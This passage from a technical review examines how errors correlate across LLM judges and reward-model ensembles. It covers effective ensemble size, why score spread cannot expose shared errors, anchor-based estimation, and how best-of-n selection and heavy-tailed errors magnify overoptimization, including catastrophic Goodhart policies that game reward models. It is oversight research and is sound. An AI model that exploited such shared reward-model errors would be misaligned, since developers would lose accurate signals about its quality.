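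*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend with its chance-adjusted measure. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes more similar to those of equally accurate models from other developers, and question difficulty did not seem to explain this. Both studies date from 2025, so the correlation among today's stronger models may be higher.

Reward models give numbers instead of votes, and the few measurements on numerical outputs are even less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Between models from different companies, deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77.

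| Study | Models | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges | relation between sentences, three datasets | 0.33 to 0.39 (votes) | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli | 9 judges | choosing the better answer | 0.44 (votes) | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | checking product labels | 0.36 (votes) | 2.6 |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 20 models | rating résumés | 0.65 (ratings) | 1.5 |
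| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | forecasting | 0.77 (forecasts) | 1.2 |

The effective numbers in the last two rows come from applying the earlier formula to the published correlations.

All these figures depend on the reference that defines an error. If the reference is wrong, every model that gave the right answer appears to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise of variance τ² in the reference adds τ² both to the variance of each model's error and to the covariance of every pair. If the models' errors have a true correlation of ρ = 0.2 and variance σ² = 1, and τ² = 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.7/1.5, or 0.47, and an ensemble of five appears to be worth 1.7 independent models instead of 2.8.

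This happened in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), where all 37 models missed 160 of some 12,000 exam questions. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. The forecasting figure is probably inflated too, because the outcome of an uncertain event is partly chance, and even perfect forecasters would share the error due to chance. Ambiguous items could have inflated Kohli's correlations, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labelers agreed.

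### Why a panel can still beat a large judge

Two years before Kohli's study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported that a panel of models judged answers well. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, each judge saw a reference answer and decided whether another model's answer matched it. The table gives each judge's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.

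| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at less than a seventh of the cost, but most of its members did so on their own. On Natural Questions, Haiku alone accounts for 0.122 of the panel's 0.136 advantage, and on HotpotQA it did better than the panel. Voting added at most 0.014 to the best member's score, a small gain, as one would expect from judges with correlated errors. GPT-4 was also a weak judge on this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that it brought in too much outside knowledge, and a prompt telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

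The studies' different baselines reconcile the two results better than Kohli's explanation, which is that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. Their tables list every judge, and their main comparison is with GPT-4. A panel can beat GPT-4 without beating its own best member. The members' accuracy also matters. The three small models in Verga and colleagues' panel were about equally good, so voting lost little, whereas on one of Kohli's datasets the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and weaker judges pulled the panel down to 77.7%. *SynthAVE* reports a panel that outperformed all its members with only 2.6 effective votes, so high correlation makes the gain small but doesn't rule it out.

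With a panel, the developer also doesn't need to know the best judge in advance. Haiku was the best judge on two of the datasets above and Command R on the third, and finding the best one requires human labels. Finally, some biases are specific to one model family. On one set of harder questions, Verga and colleagues found that the judge that most overrated a model's answers was the model itself. In a panel of three, the other two members can outvote such a bias if they don't share it.

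Shared errors may cancel less completely when the judges resemble the model they are evaluating. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%. Across all nine judges, more similar models received higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The result is correlational, but it suggests that reward models may miss the mistakes that a policy from the same model family tends to make.

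### From judges to reward models

The studies of trained reward models by Christian, Fein, Wang and their colleagues identify common biases and some of their causes, but they don't report an error correlation for an ensemble. The correlations above come from prompted language models. Kohli's RewardBench test is the closest to reward modeling because its judges chose between two answers, but none of them had been trained on a common set of comparisons.

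The members of a typical reward model ensemble probably share more error than the judges on these panels. The members start from the same network and learn from the same dataset, while the judges came from companies with separate pretraining and labeling. The correlation between votes is also lower than the correlation between the underlying scores. Under the normal model used earlier for voting, Kohli's 0.39 corresponds to a score correlation of about 0.59 for judges that err 32% of the time. At that correlation, averaging any number of models reduces error no more than averaging 1.7 independent models would.

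However, the judges' correlations may overstate the correlation that matters for best-of-n, because they are computed across questions and some questions are hard for every model. Best-of-n is unaffected by a mistake that raises or lowers the scores of all the answers to a prompt equally. Kohli attributes at most 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first dataset to difficulty, but measures difficulty by human disagreement, which may miss what is hard for a language model. The figure of two effective votes is therefore only a rough guide for reward models. To find the value for a particular ensemble, a developer has to score several answers of known quality per prompt and compute the correlation between the models' errors within prompts.

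## What the average and the spread of scores each reveal

Measuring error correlation requires answers of known quality, which are expensive to obtain. The spread of the members' scores is easy to compute, but a small spread does not show that the average score is right. An error that all members share moves their scores together, so it changes the average without changing the spread.

### How the error variance divides

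For one answer, the spread D is the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean R:

D = (1/J) Σⱼ (rⱼ − R)²

True quality is part of every member's score, so it cancels out of rⱼ − R. If the prompt constant is also the same for all members, only eⱼ − ē remains, the member's error minus the average error. The average of its square over the members equals the average of eⱼ² minus ē². Over many answers, the first of these averages σ² and the second is the variance of the average error, so

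expected spread = σ² − σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ) = σ²((J − 1)/J)(1 − ρ)

The expected spread and the variance of the average error therefore always add up to σ². For five members with σ² = 1:

| Error correlation | Variance of the average error | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the smallest spread has the least accurate average. But a small spread can also come from accurate members, so the spread alone doesn't show how accurate the average is. Five members with σ² = 0.1 and independent errors also have an expected spread of 0.08, but the error variance of their average is 0.02 instead of 0.92.

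If each member's error is a shared error plus an independent individual error uⱼ, the expected spread is ((J − 1)/J)Var(u). This doesn't depend on the shared error, whatever the number of members J.

Prompt constants that differ between members add to the spread. In the earlier example of two models whose constants differ by seven points, the constants add 12.25 to the spread of every answer to that prompt. A developer can remove them by computing the spread of the score difference between two answers to the same prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did this for ten reward models and found that the models also disagreed about the differences, so constants did not explain all of their disagreement. But the ten models were separate scoring layers on one network, so their spread could reveal little about errors from that shared network.

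Real ensembles follow the formula only roughly. Afrin and Shihab fitted the equal-variance model to two reward models and obtained σ² ≈ 0.84 and ρ ≈ 0.65. These values give a predicted spread of 0.147, but the measured spread was 0.176.

### Five models that agree on the wrong answer

Suppose five models score two answers to the same prompt, and their prompt constants are all zero.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
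|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.6, 1.2, 1.9, 0.8, 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Spread (variance) | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| True quality | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The models all give A nearly the same score, which is about 1.5 points too high. Their scores for B vary widely, but the errors cancel, so the average is exactly right. Best-of-2 with the average score therefore picks A, even though it is 1.2 points worse than B. Penalizing spread, a combining rule discussed later, would widen A's lead.

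An exact identity connects the numbers in the table. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) attributes it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1995:

(R − q)² = average of (rⱼ − q)² − D

For A, the members' average squared error is 2.254, the spread is 0.004, and the squared error of the mean is 2.25. For B, the three numbers are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The spread is the squared error that averaging removes. It doesn't show how much is left, because that also depends on the members' average squared error.

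The example is invented, but judges do tend to agree on one another's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 high-confidence errors by one model, Decider Choice, with the verdicts of three language-model judges. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 120.7. Some of these may be errors in the reference labels, since the human raters were unanimous on only 5 of the 72 non-medical cases, but the physicians were unanimous on all 12 medical cases.

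### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the limitation applies to every statistic computed from the members' scores, including the full covariance matrix. Take any function h(x, y) of the prompt and the answer that averages zero over the policy's answers to each prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

new quality = q + h

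new error = eⱼ − h

The score is the sum of quality, constant and error, so h cancels and no score changes. The spread doesn't change either, because every member's error has moved by the same amount. But the average error is now ē − h, so the same scores are consistent with two different values for the ensemble's average error.

In the example, suppose the policy produces A and B equally often, and let h be +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other answer. A now has quality 1.5 and B has quality 0.7, so the ensemble was right to prefer A. For a more realistic case, let h grow with the length of the answer. Either readers don't care about length and all the models wrongly reward it, or readers do value length and the models are right. The scores are the same in both cases, however many answers and ensemble members the developer collects.

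The proof does not require equal error variances, normal distributions or any particular number of members. It lets quality and error take any form, so one can avoid its conclusion either by restricting that form or by using outside information. The tests for bias described in the previous section use outside information. Adding redundant spacing to answers can expose a shared error only because the developer already knows that spacing doesn't make an answer better.

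Errors that only some members share do show up in the scores. If two Llama-based members have a common error that three Gemma-based members lack, the Llama pair's scores will covary more strongly with each other than with the rest. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses this to estimate the variance of the error common to a model family, by subtracting the average covariance across families from the average covariance within them. In simulations with six judges from three families, the method estimated family error variances of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49 as 0.088, 0.248 and 0.488. It cannot detect an error that all the families share.

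### What CARE assumes instead

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) claim to separate quality from shared errors without ground-truth labels. Their claim is consistent with the proof because their method restricts the form that quality and error can take. It treats the judges' scores as the result of one hidden quality factor and several hidden confounders, such as length or style. The method has two versions.

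The first version, CARE-SVD, inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into a sparse part, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, which represents the hidden factors. It then breaks the low-rank part into directions, each a list of how strongly one factor affects each judge. These directions are unique only if the factors are independent and differ in strength, and the directions are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. CARE takes the strongest direction to be quality.

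The assumption that confounders are orthogonal to quality excludes the shared errors that matter most for reward model ensembles. If five members respond equally to quality, its direction is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A length bias that affects all five equally has the same direction, so the method would merge the two into one factor and label it as quality. A bias with direction (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) is orthogonal to quality, but its entries sum to zero, so it already cancels in the plain average. More generally, when members respond equally to quality and have independent individual errors of equal size, averaging already removes any confounder that satisfies the assumption.

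CARE-SVD helps more when the judges are unequal. For example, if some judges respond only to quality and others only to length, orthogonality holds and CARE can give weight to the first group alone. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors in the estimated directions.

CARE-Tensor, the second version, doesn't need orthogonality. It assumes that answers fall into four types (good or bad, with or without the confounder) and that the judges can be divided into three groups whose scores are independent once the type is known. Products of scores from the three groups then determine how common each type is and what scores it receives. The calculation doesn't show which types are good, so CARE labels the two that score highest along the strongest shared direction as good. Suppose equally responsive judges give short good answers an average of 6,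 long good answers 8, short bad answers 3 and long bad answers 7. The rule would then label all long answers as good, even the bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues recognize that the strongest factor may not be quality and suggest two other ways to choose a factor. One is to prefer a factor that affects all competent judges about equally, but a bias they all share could also meet that criterion. The other is to use a small set of human-rated answers, which adds outside information.

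CARE was tested on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 language models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than every other method. The largest cited reduction in error, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset. Relative to the plain average on the same dataset, the reduction is 9%. The reported overall reduction of 17.4% relative to the plain average pools raw errors, so one dataset with much larger errors dominates it. The mean of the six separate reductions is 15%.

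CARE-Tensor was more accurate than the plain average on all six datasets with classifications or preferences, with 81.4% against 68.3% in the best case. CARE-SVD was less accurate than the plain average on three of the six, and on a dataset of Reddit preferences it scored 54.3% against 63.4%. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics, described earlier, CARE-SVD picked a correct answer for 11 of the 120 problems, one fewer than the plain average.

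CARE therefore seems useful for panels of unequal judges whose biases partly differ. Its results don't show that it can find an error shared by reward models trained on the same comparisons, and its assumptions give no reason to expect that it would.

### What one or two anchors can measure

The alternative to structural assumptions is an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a human label, an exact answer check or a held-out judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. Their ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

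With one anchor, the developer estimates each member's error by subtracting the anchor's value from the member's score. If the anchor equals true quality plus its own noise η, the estimate is eⱼ − η. The same η appears in every member's estimate, so it looks exactly like a shared error, as the previous section explained for noisy references.

A second anchor removes the problem if its noise is independent of the first anchor's and of the ensemble's errors. Instead of squaring the estimated error of the average, the developer multiplies the two estimates:

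(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

The last three terms average to zero over many answers, which leaves the variance of the average error. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation with four members and an error correlation of 0.5, where the true variance is 0.625.

| Noise variance of each anchor | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
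| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

To remove the prompt constants as well, the developer draws two answers per prompt, estimates the average score's error on each, and subtracts one estimate from the other. Doing this with each anchor gives two differences per prompt, and half the average of their product is the estimated variance. Guaranteeing that this estimate is close takes a lot of data. On school mathematics, with 80 pairs of answers, Afrin and Shihab obtained a typical estimate of 0.017 but had to add a margin of about 0.61 for a statistical guarantee. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the estimate may be much more accurate than the margin suggests.

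Meteorologists use the same idea, called triple collocation, which Stoffelen introduced in 1998. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) applied it to two kinds of satellite wind measurement and to weather balloons. If the three systems' errors are uncorrelated, the average product of one system's differences from the other two is that system's error variance. The study left out ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, because it takes in data from two of the three systems and so isn't independent of them. For the same reason, a held-out judge trained on the ensemble's own comparisons would be an unsuitable anchor.

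### Anchors that share the ensemble's errors

Having anchors with independent errors matters more than having many anchors. Suppose an ensemble has five members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6. The variance of their average error is 0.68, of which 0.60 comes from shared error and 0.08 from individual errors. If one anchor contains the same shared error, subtracting that anchor from the scores cancels the shared error, so the two-anchor method returns 0.08 instead of 0.68, even if the second anchor is perfect. If the anchors' errors are instead correlated only with each other, the estimate is too high by their covariance.

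Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, Llama and Mistral, as candidate anchors. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each anchor's score were true quality plus independent noise, the correlation should not be negative. So on the open-ended prompts, either the anchors' errors were related to each other or to quality, or the two models were measuring different things. The positive correlation on mathematics is consistent with independent noise but doesn't prove it, since a shared bias would also produce one.

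The choice of anchor also changed how far the ensemble's selections appeared to fall short of the best available answers. On the open-ended prompts, the average shortfall was 4.0 points according to one anchor and 7.3 according to the other. On mathematics, the anchors could be judged against an exact check of the final answer. When at least one answer was correct, one anchor ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other 66%. Open-ended prompts have no such check, so Afrin and Shihab present the open-ended comparison as a sensitivity analysis and confirm the two-anchor method only in simulation.

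New human labels aren't independent either if they come from the people who supplied the training comparisons, because they will repeat those people's biases. Experts with more time, or people who check the facts before judging, would provide better reference labels.

Sunkavalli tries to measure how much of the judges' shared error an anchor contains, instead of assuming that it contains none. The model gives every judge the same response to quality and to one shared error, while each anchor may contain any amount of that error. Let K be the covariance between two judges' scores, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the average judge score and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

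variance of quality = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

If K = 1.6, M₁ = 1.0, M₂ = 1.3 and P = 1.0, the variance of quality is 0.3/0.3 = 1.0, which leaves 0.6 of K for the judges' shared error. M₁ equals this variance, so the first anchor is clean, but M₂ exceeds it by 0.3, so the second is contaminated. A developer who trusted the second anchor would have taken 1.3 as the variance of quality and estimated the shared error at 0.3, half its true size.

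Treating a contaminated anchor as clean can also make a second contaminated anchor look clean. In a simulation by Sunkavalli, the second anchor's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. A method that assumed the first anchor was clean estimated this correlation correctly when that was true. When the first anchor's error had a correlation of 0.6 with the shared error, the method estimated the second anchor's correlation as −0.002.

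The formula is undefined when an anchor contains the shared error at full strength, because the denominator is then zero. If a bias affects all the judges and both anchors equally, the formula cannot detect it and counts it as quality. This is the identification problem again, because the anchors now share the judges' error.

The method also hasn't fit any real panel tested so far. Sunkavalli's preliminary test checks whether the covariances between judges are all equal, as the model requires. A panel of three human raters of short stories failed it, as did a panel of six language models from six providers. For the language models, Sunkavalli constructed anchors whose correlations with the shared error were 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applied despite the failed test, the formula returned 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. For now, developers have to justify an anchor's independence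 by how they obtained it, and the case is strongest for exact answer checks.

### Comparing scores with an anchor within prompts

Even with a good anchor, an ensemble can look better than it is if the developer pools answers to different prompts. Landesberg showed this with a single judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Across all the answers, its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. But choosing its top-rated answer to each prompt gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

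The correlation was misleading because differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected this. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets, the correlation fell to 0.27. Best-of-n can use only the variation within prompts, which accounts for about 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

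Ties made the selection worse. Although the judge could give any rating from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same rating about two thirds of the time. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the recovered improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, some of which included a deliberately bad answer. But in a stricter best-of-4 test with a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than separate ratings.

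The gap also appeared with other judges. On 500 of the prompts, all five judges that Landesberg tested had a higher correlation overall than within prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
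| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Rescaling the ratings to better match the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve selection, because it barely changed the order of the answers. Landesberg studied prompted judges and did not train a policy. Pooling prompts makes even less sense for reward models fitted to comparisons, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant that can raise or lower the overall correlation without affecting any choice between answers.

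### What the spread is good for

A large spread shows that some members are wrong, since they cannot all be right about the same answer. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested how well the spread predicts errors in the average verdict of five trained preference models, which take two answers and output the probability that the first is better. On held-out prompts, the average verdict matched the reference label in 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons with the smallest spread and 59.4% of the tenth with the largest. When one correct and one incorrect verdict were picked at random, the incorrect one had the larger spread 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

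A large spread is a real but weak sign of error. The tenth of comparisons with the largest spread had an error rate of 40.6%, compared with 24.3% overall, so it contained only about a sixth of all the errors. Part of the relationship between spread and error may also be unrelated to the members' individual errors. Probabilities that average 0.95 cannot spread as widely as probabilities that average 0.5, so a small spread partly reflects a confident average prediction.

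The spread can also help a developer decide which answers to send to a more reliable but costlier judge. Landesberg found that disagreement between repeated ratings, or the width of a confidence interval, correlated at about 0.26 with the benefit of a second opinion. Choosing cases this way captured 26% of the benefit of perfect choices. The gap between the top two scores was a poor guide. Landesberg considers sending random cases a strong baseline for low-stakes uses.

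Afrin and Shihab suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous prompts, score ranges where the members are poorly calibrated, and answers whose labels would change the members most. Active learning, covered in a later section, is based on the last of these uses. They advise against treating agreement as proof that a score is correct. A developer who discards every answer with a large spread may throw out difficult but harmless cases, such as answer B, and keep answers that all the members overrate. To find the overrated answers, the developer has to spend part of the labeling budget on answers with high scores and little spread, which a rule based on disagreement would never select.

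## How picking the best of many answers magnifies shared error

An ensemble's errors average zero by definition over the starting policy's answers to a prompt, but its error on the answer it picks tends to be positive, because an answer can score highest by being good or by being overrated. Suppose 32 answers are equally good and the error in the ensemble's average score for each has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Best-of-32 then returns the answer with the largest error, and its score is on average 2.07 points too high. With 1,024 answers, it is 3.25 points too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates what is for sale.

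Most of the error that selection magnifies is shared by the reward models. When five models have an error correlation of 0.6, shared error makes up 88% of the variance of their average error.

### A bound on the largest error

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the errors in the combined score of n answers to one prompt. Assume that for every number λ, the average of exp(λz) over the policy's answers is at most exp(λ²v/2). A normal distribution with mean zero and variance v satisfies this with equality. For other distributions, the condition means that the tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. For any positive λ,

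exp(λ·E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(λ·max z)] ≤ E[exp(λz₁)] + … + E[exp(λzₙ)] ≤ n·exp(λ²v/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curves upward, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum, and the third is the assumption. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max z] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2

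The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), which gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v log n)

The argument does not require the n answers to be independent. The chosen answer's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the bound also covers the average overstatement, which is how much the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality, ignoring the prompt constant.

Afrin and Shihab use the same argument to bound the quality that selection loses. Let A be the chosen answer and B the truly best of the n. A scored at least as high as B, so q_A + z_A ≥ q_B + z_B, and therefore

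q_B − q_A ≤ z_A − z_B

The right-hand side is at most the largest error minus the smallest. The bound applies to the smallest error too, with the sign reversed, so the average loss is at most 2√(2v log n).

### Five correlated models against one

The value of v comes from the variance formula for the average error. The table gives the bound on the largest error, and the bound on lost quality is twice that.

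| Models | v | n = 32 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | σ² | 2.63σ | 3.72σ |
| Five, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68σ² | 2.17σ | 3.07σ |
| No limit, ρ = 0.6 | 0.60σ² | 2.04σ | 2.88σ |
| Five, independent | 0.20σ² | 1.18σ | 1.67σ |

Using five correlated reward models instead of one lowers the bound by 18%, but drawing 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises it by 41%. A developer who makes both changes therefore ends up with a higher bound than before.

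The effective number of models determines how many more answers the ensemble can score before it loses its advantage. Because v equals σ² divided by the effective number, an ensemble choosing among m answers has the same bound as one model choosing among n when

m = n^(effective number)

Five models with ρ = 0.6 have an effective number of 1.47, so they can choose among about 160 answers before their bound reaches that of one model choosing among 32. Adding more models with the same correlation can raise this to about 320 answers at most. Five independent models could choose among 32⁵ answers, more than 33 million, before reaching the same bound.

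These are upper limits, and typical errors are smaller. Averages for best-of-32 can be calculated directly if quality is independent of the models' errors and all are normally distributed with variance 1. A single model then overrates its chosen answer by 1.46, and that answer is 0.61 worse than the best one available. With five models, these figures fall to 1.09 and 0.47 if the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, and to 0.38 and 0.18 if the errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab simulated this setup for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n. Average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and average lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real errors are normally distributed.

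In the Gaussian example, drawing more answers still helps. The answer that one model picks from 32 has an average quality of 1.46, against 0 for a random answer, and this average keeps rising with n. The bound limits how far the chosen answer falls short of the best one available, so it is compatible with steady improvement. Quality can fall as n grows only if the errors have heavier tails or depend on quality.

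### When only the size of the average error is known

The variance of an error does not determine how likely very large errors are. Suppose a combined score is almost exactly right except on one answer in a thousand, which it overrates by 10 points. The error variance is about 0.1, and with v = 0.1 the bound for 1,000 answers is 1.18. But 63% of random sets of 1,000 answers contain at least one overrated answer, so the largest error averages about 6.3. A developer who checked 100 answers would have a 90% chance of missing the problem.

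Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what best-of-n can guarantee without an assumption about tails. They take as given only ε², the average squared error over the starting policy's answers. With quality between 0 and 1, the loss compared with a better policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

C measures how rarely the starting policy produces the better policy's answers. If 1% of the starting policy's answers are correct, and the better policy gives only those correct answers in the same relative proportions, then C is 100. Drawing more answers shrinks the first term, because a good answer is more likely to turn up, and increases the second, because a badly overrated answer is also more likely. Going from 32 to 1,024 answers multiplies the second term by 5.7 but the Gaussian bound by only 1.4.

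Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The square root arises because overrating one answer in n by ε√n adds ε² to the average squared error, and best-of-n will usually draw at least one such answer.

An ensemble gains much less under this weaker guarantee. If ε² is the variance of the combined error, dividing it by the effective number of models lets n grow by that same factor before the second term returns to its old value. With five models and ρ = 0.6, n can therefore rise from 32 to 47, compared with about 160 under the Gaussian bound.

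When n is chosen to balance the two terms, the guaranteed loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order ε, and that best-of-n cannot reach this limit in general. If ε = 0.001, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed loss is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

Huang and colleagues propose a selection method that does reach the limit. It picks an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so one extreme score cannot decide the outcome. A separate parameter sets how cautious the method is, and drawing more answers does not worsen the guarantee. One test on school mathematics used the small language model Phi-3-Mini, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and 8,192 answers per problem. Best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the starting policy,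 while the cautious method, with its parameter tuned, was 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Across tasks, many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that tasks with only right and wrong answers favor best-of-n, because their theory predicts that it comes close to the limit on such tasks.

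### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Suppose the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.02 nats, because it changes so few answers. Raising a normally distributed score by 15 standard deviations would take at least 112 nats.

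If the extreme scores come from error, the new policy's average quality is almost the same as before, no matter how high its average score is. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but do not show that training would find them.

A similar result holds for choosing answers with scores above a threshold. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the chosen answers returns to that of the starting policy, because an extreme score almost always comes from one extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

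*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding results for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and error is independent of quality. With Gaussian errors, the chosen answer's quality keeps rising toward the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average quality of a random answer. In simulations with Student's t errors, whose tails can be made heavier or lighter, quality peaked and then fell within 512 answers for the heaviest tails. For the lightest tails simulated, it was still rising at 512 answers, although it would eventually fall too.

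Heavy-tailed errors stay heavy-tailed when averaged. If five models have independent errors with tails that fall like 1/t³, their average error exceeds a given high level about one twenty-fifth as often as a single model's error does, but its tail still falls like 1/t³. If the models instead share a heavy-tailed error, averaging doesn't make large values of that error any rarer.

Measurements suggest that heavy tails are uncommon, at least within the range tested. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, though its scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found little to exploit. Using the best sequence for 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13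 nats. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them, and both reward models are old and small by present standards.

Gui and colleagues examined correctness directly in public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering four policies, five tasks and many reward models. Accuracy among the top-scoring answers rarely turned downward, and did so only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, there was no statistically supported decline in accuracy for any reward model given both the question and the answer. With a reward model given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

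Such tests are weak evidence about larger values of n. Best-of-n selects mainly from the top 1/n of the score distribution, so a defect confined to the top thousandth rarely affects the choice among 32 answers but can determine the choice among 5,000. A developer can measure the tail of the scores without labels, and *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses such an estimate to decide how cautiously to select for each prompt. But no statistic computed from the scores alone can show whether the highest-scoring answers are excellent or overrated.

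### Errors that depend on quality

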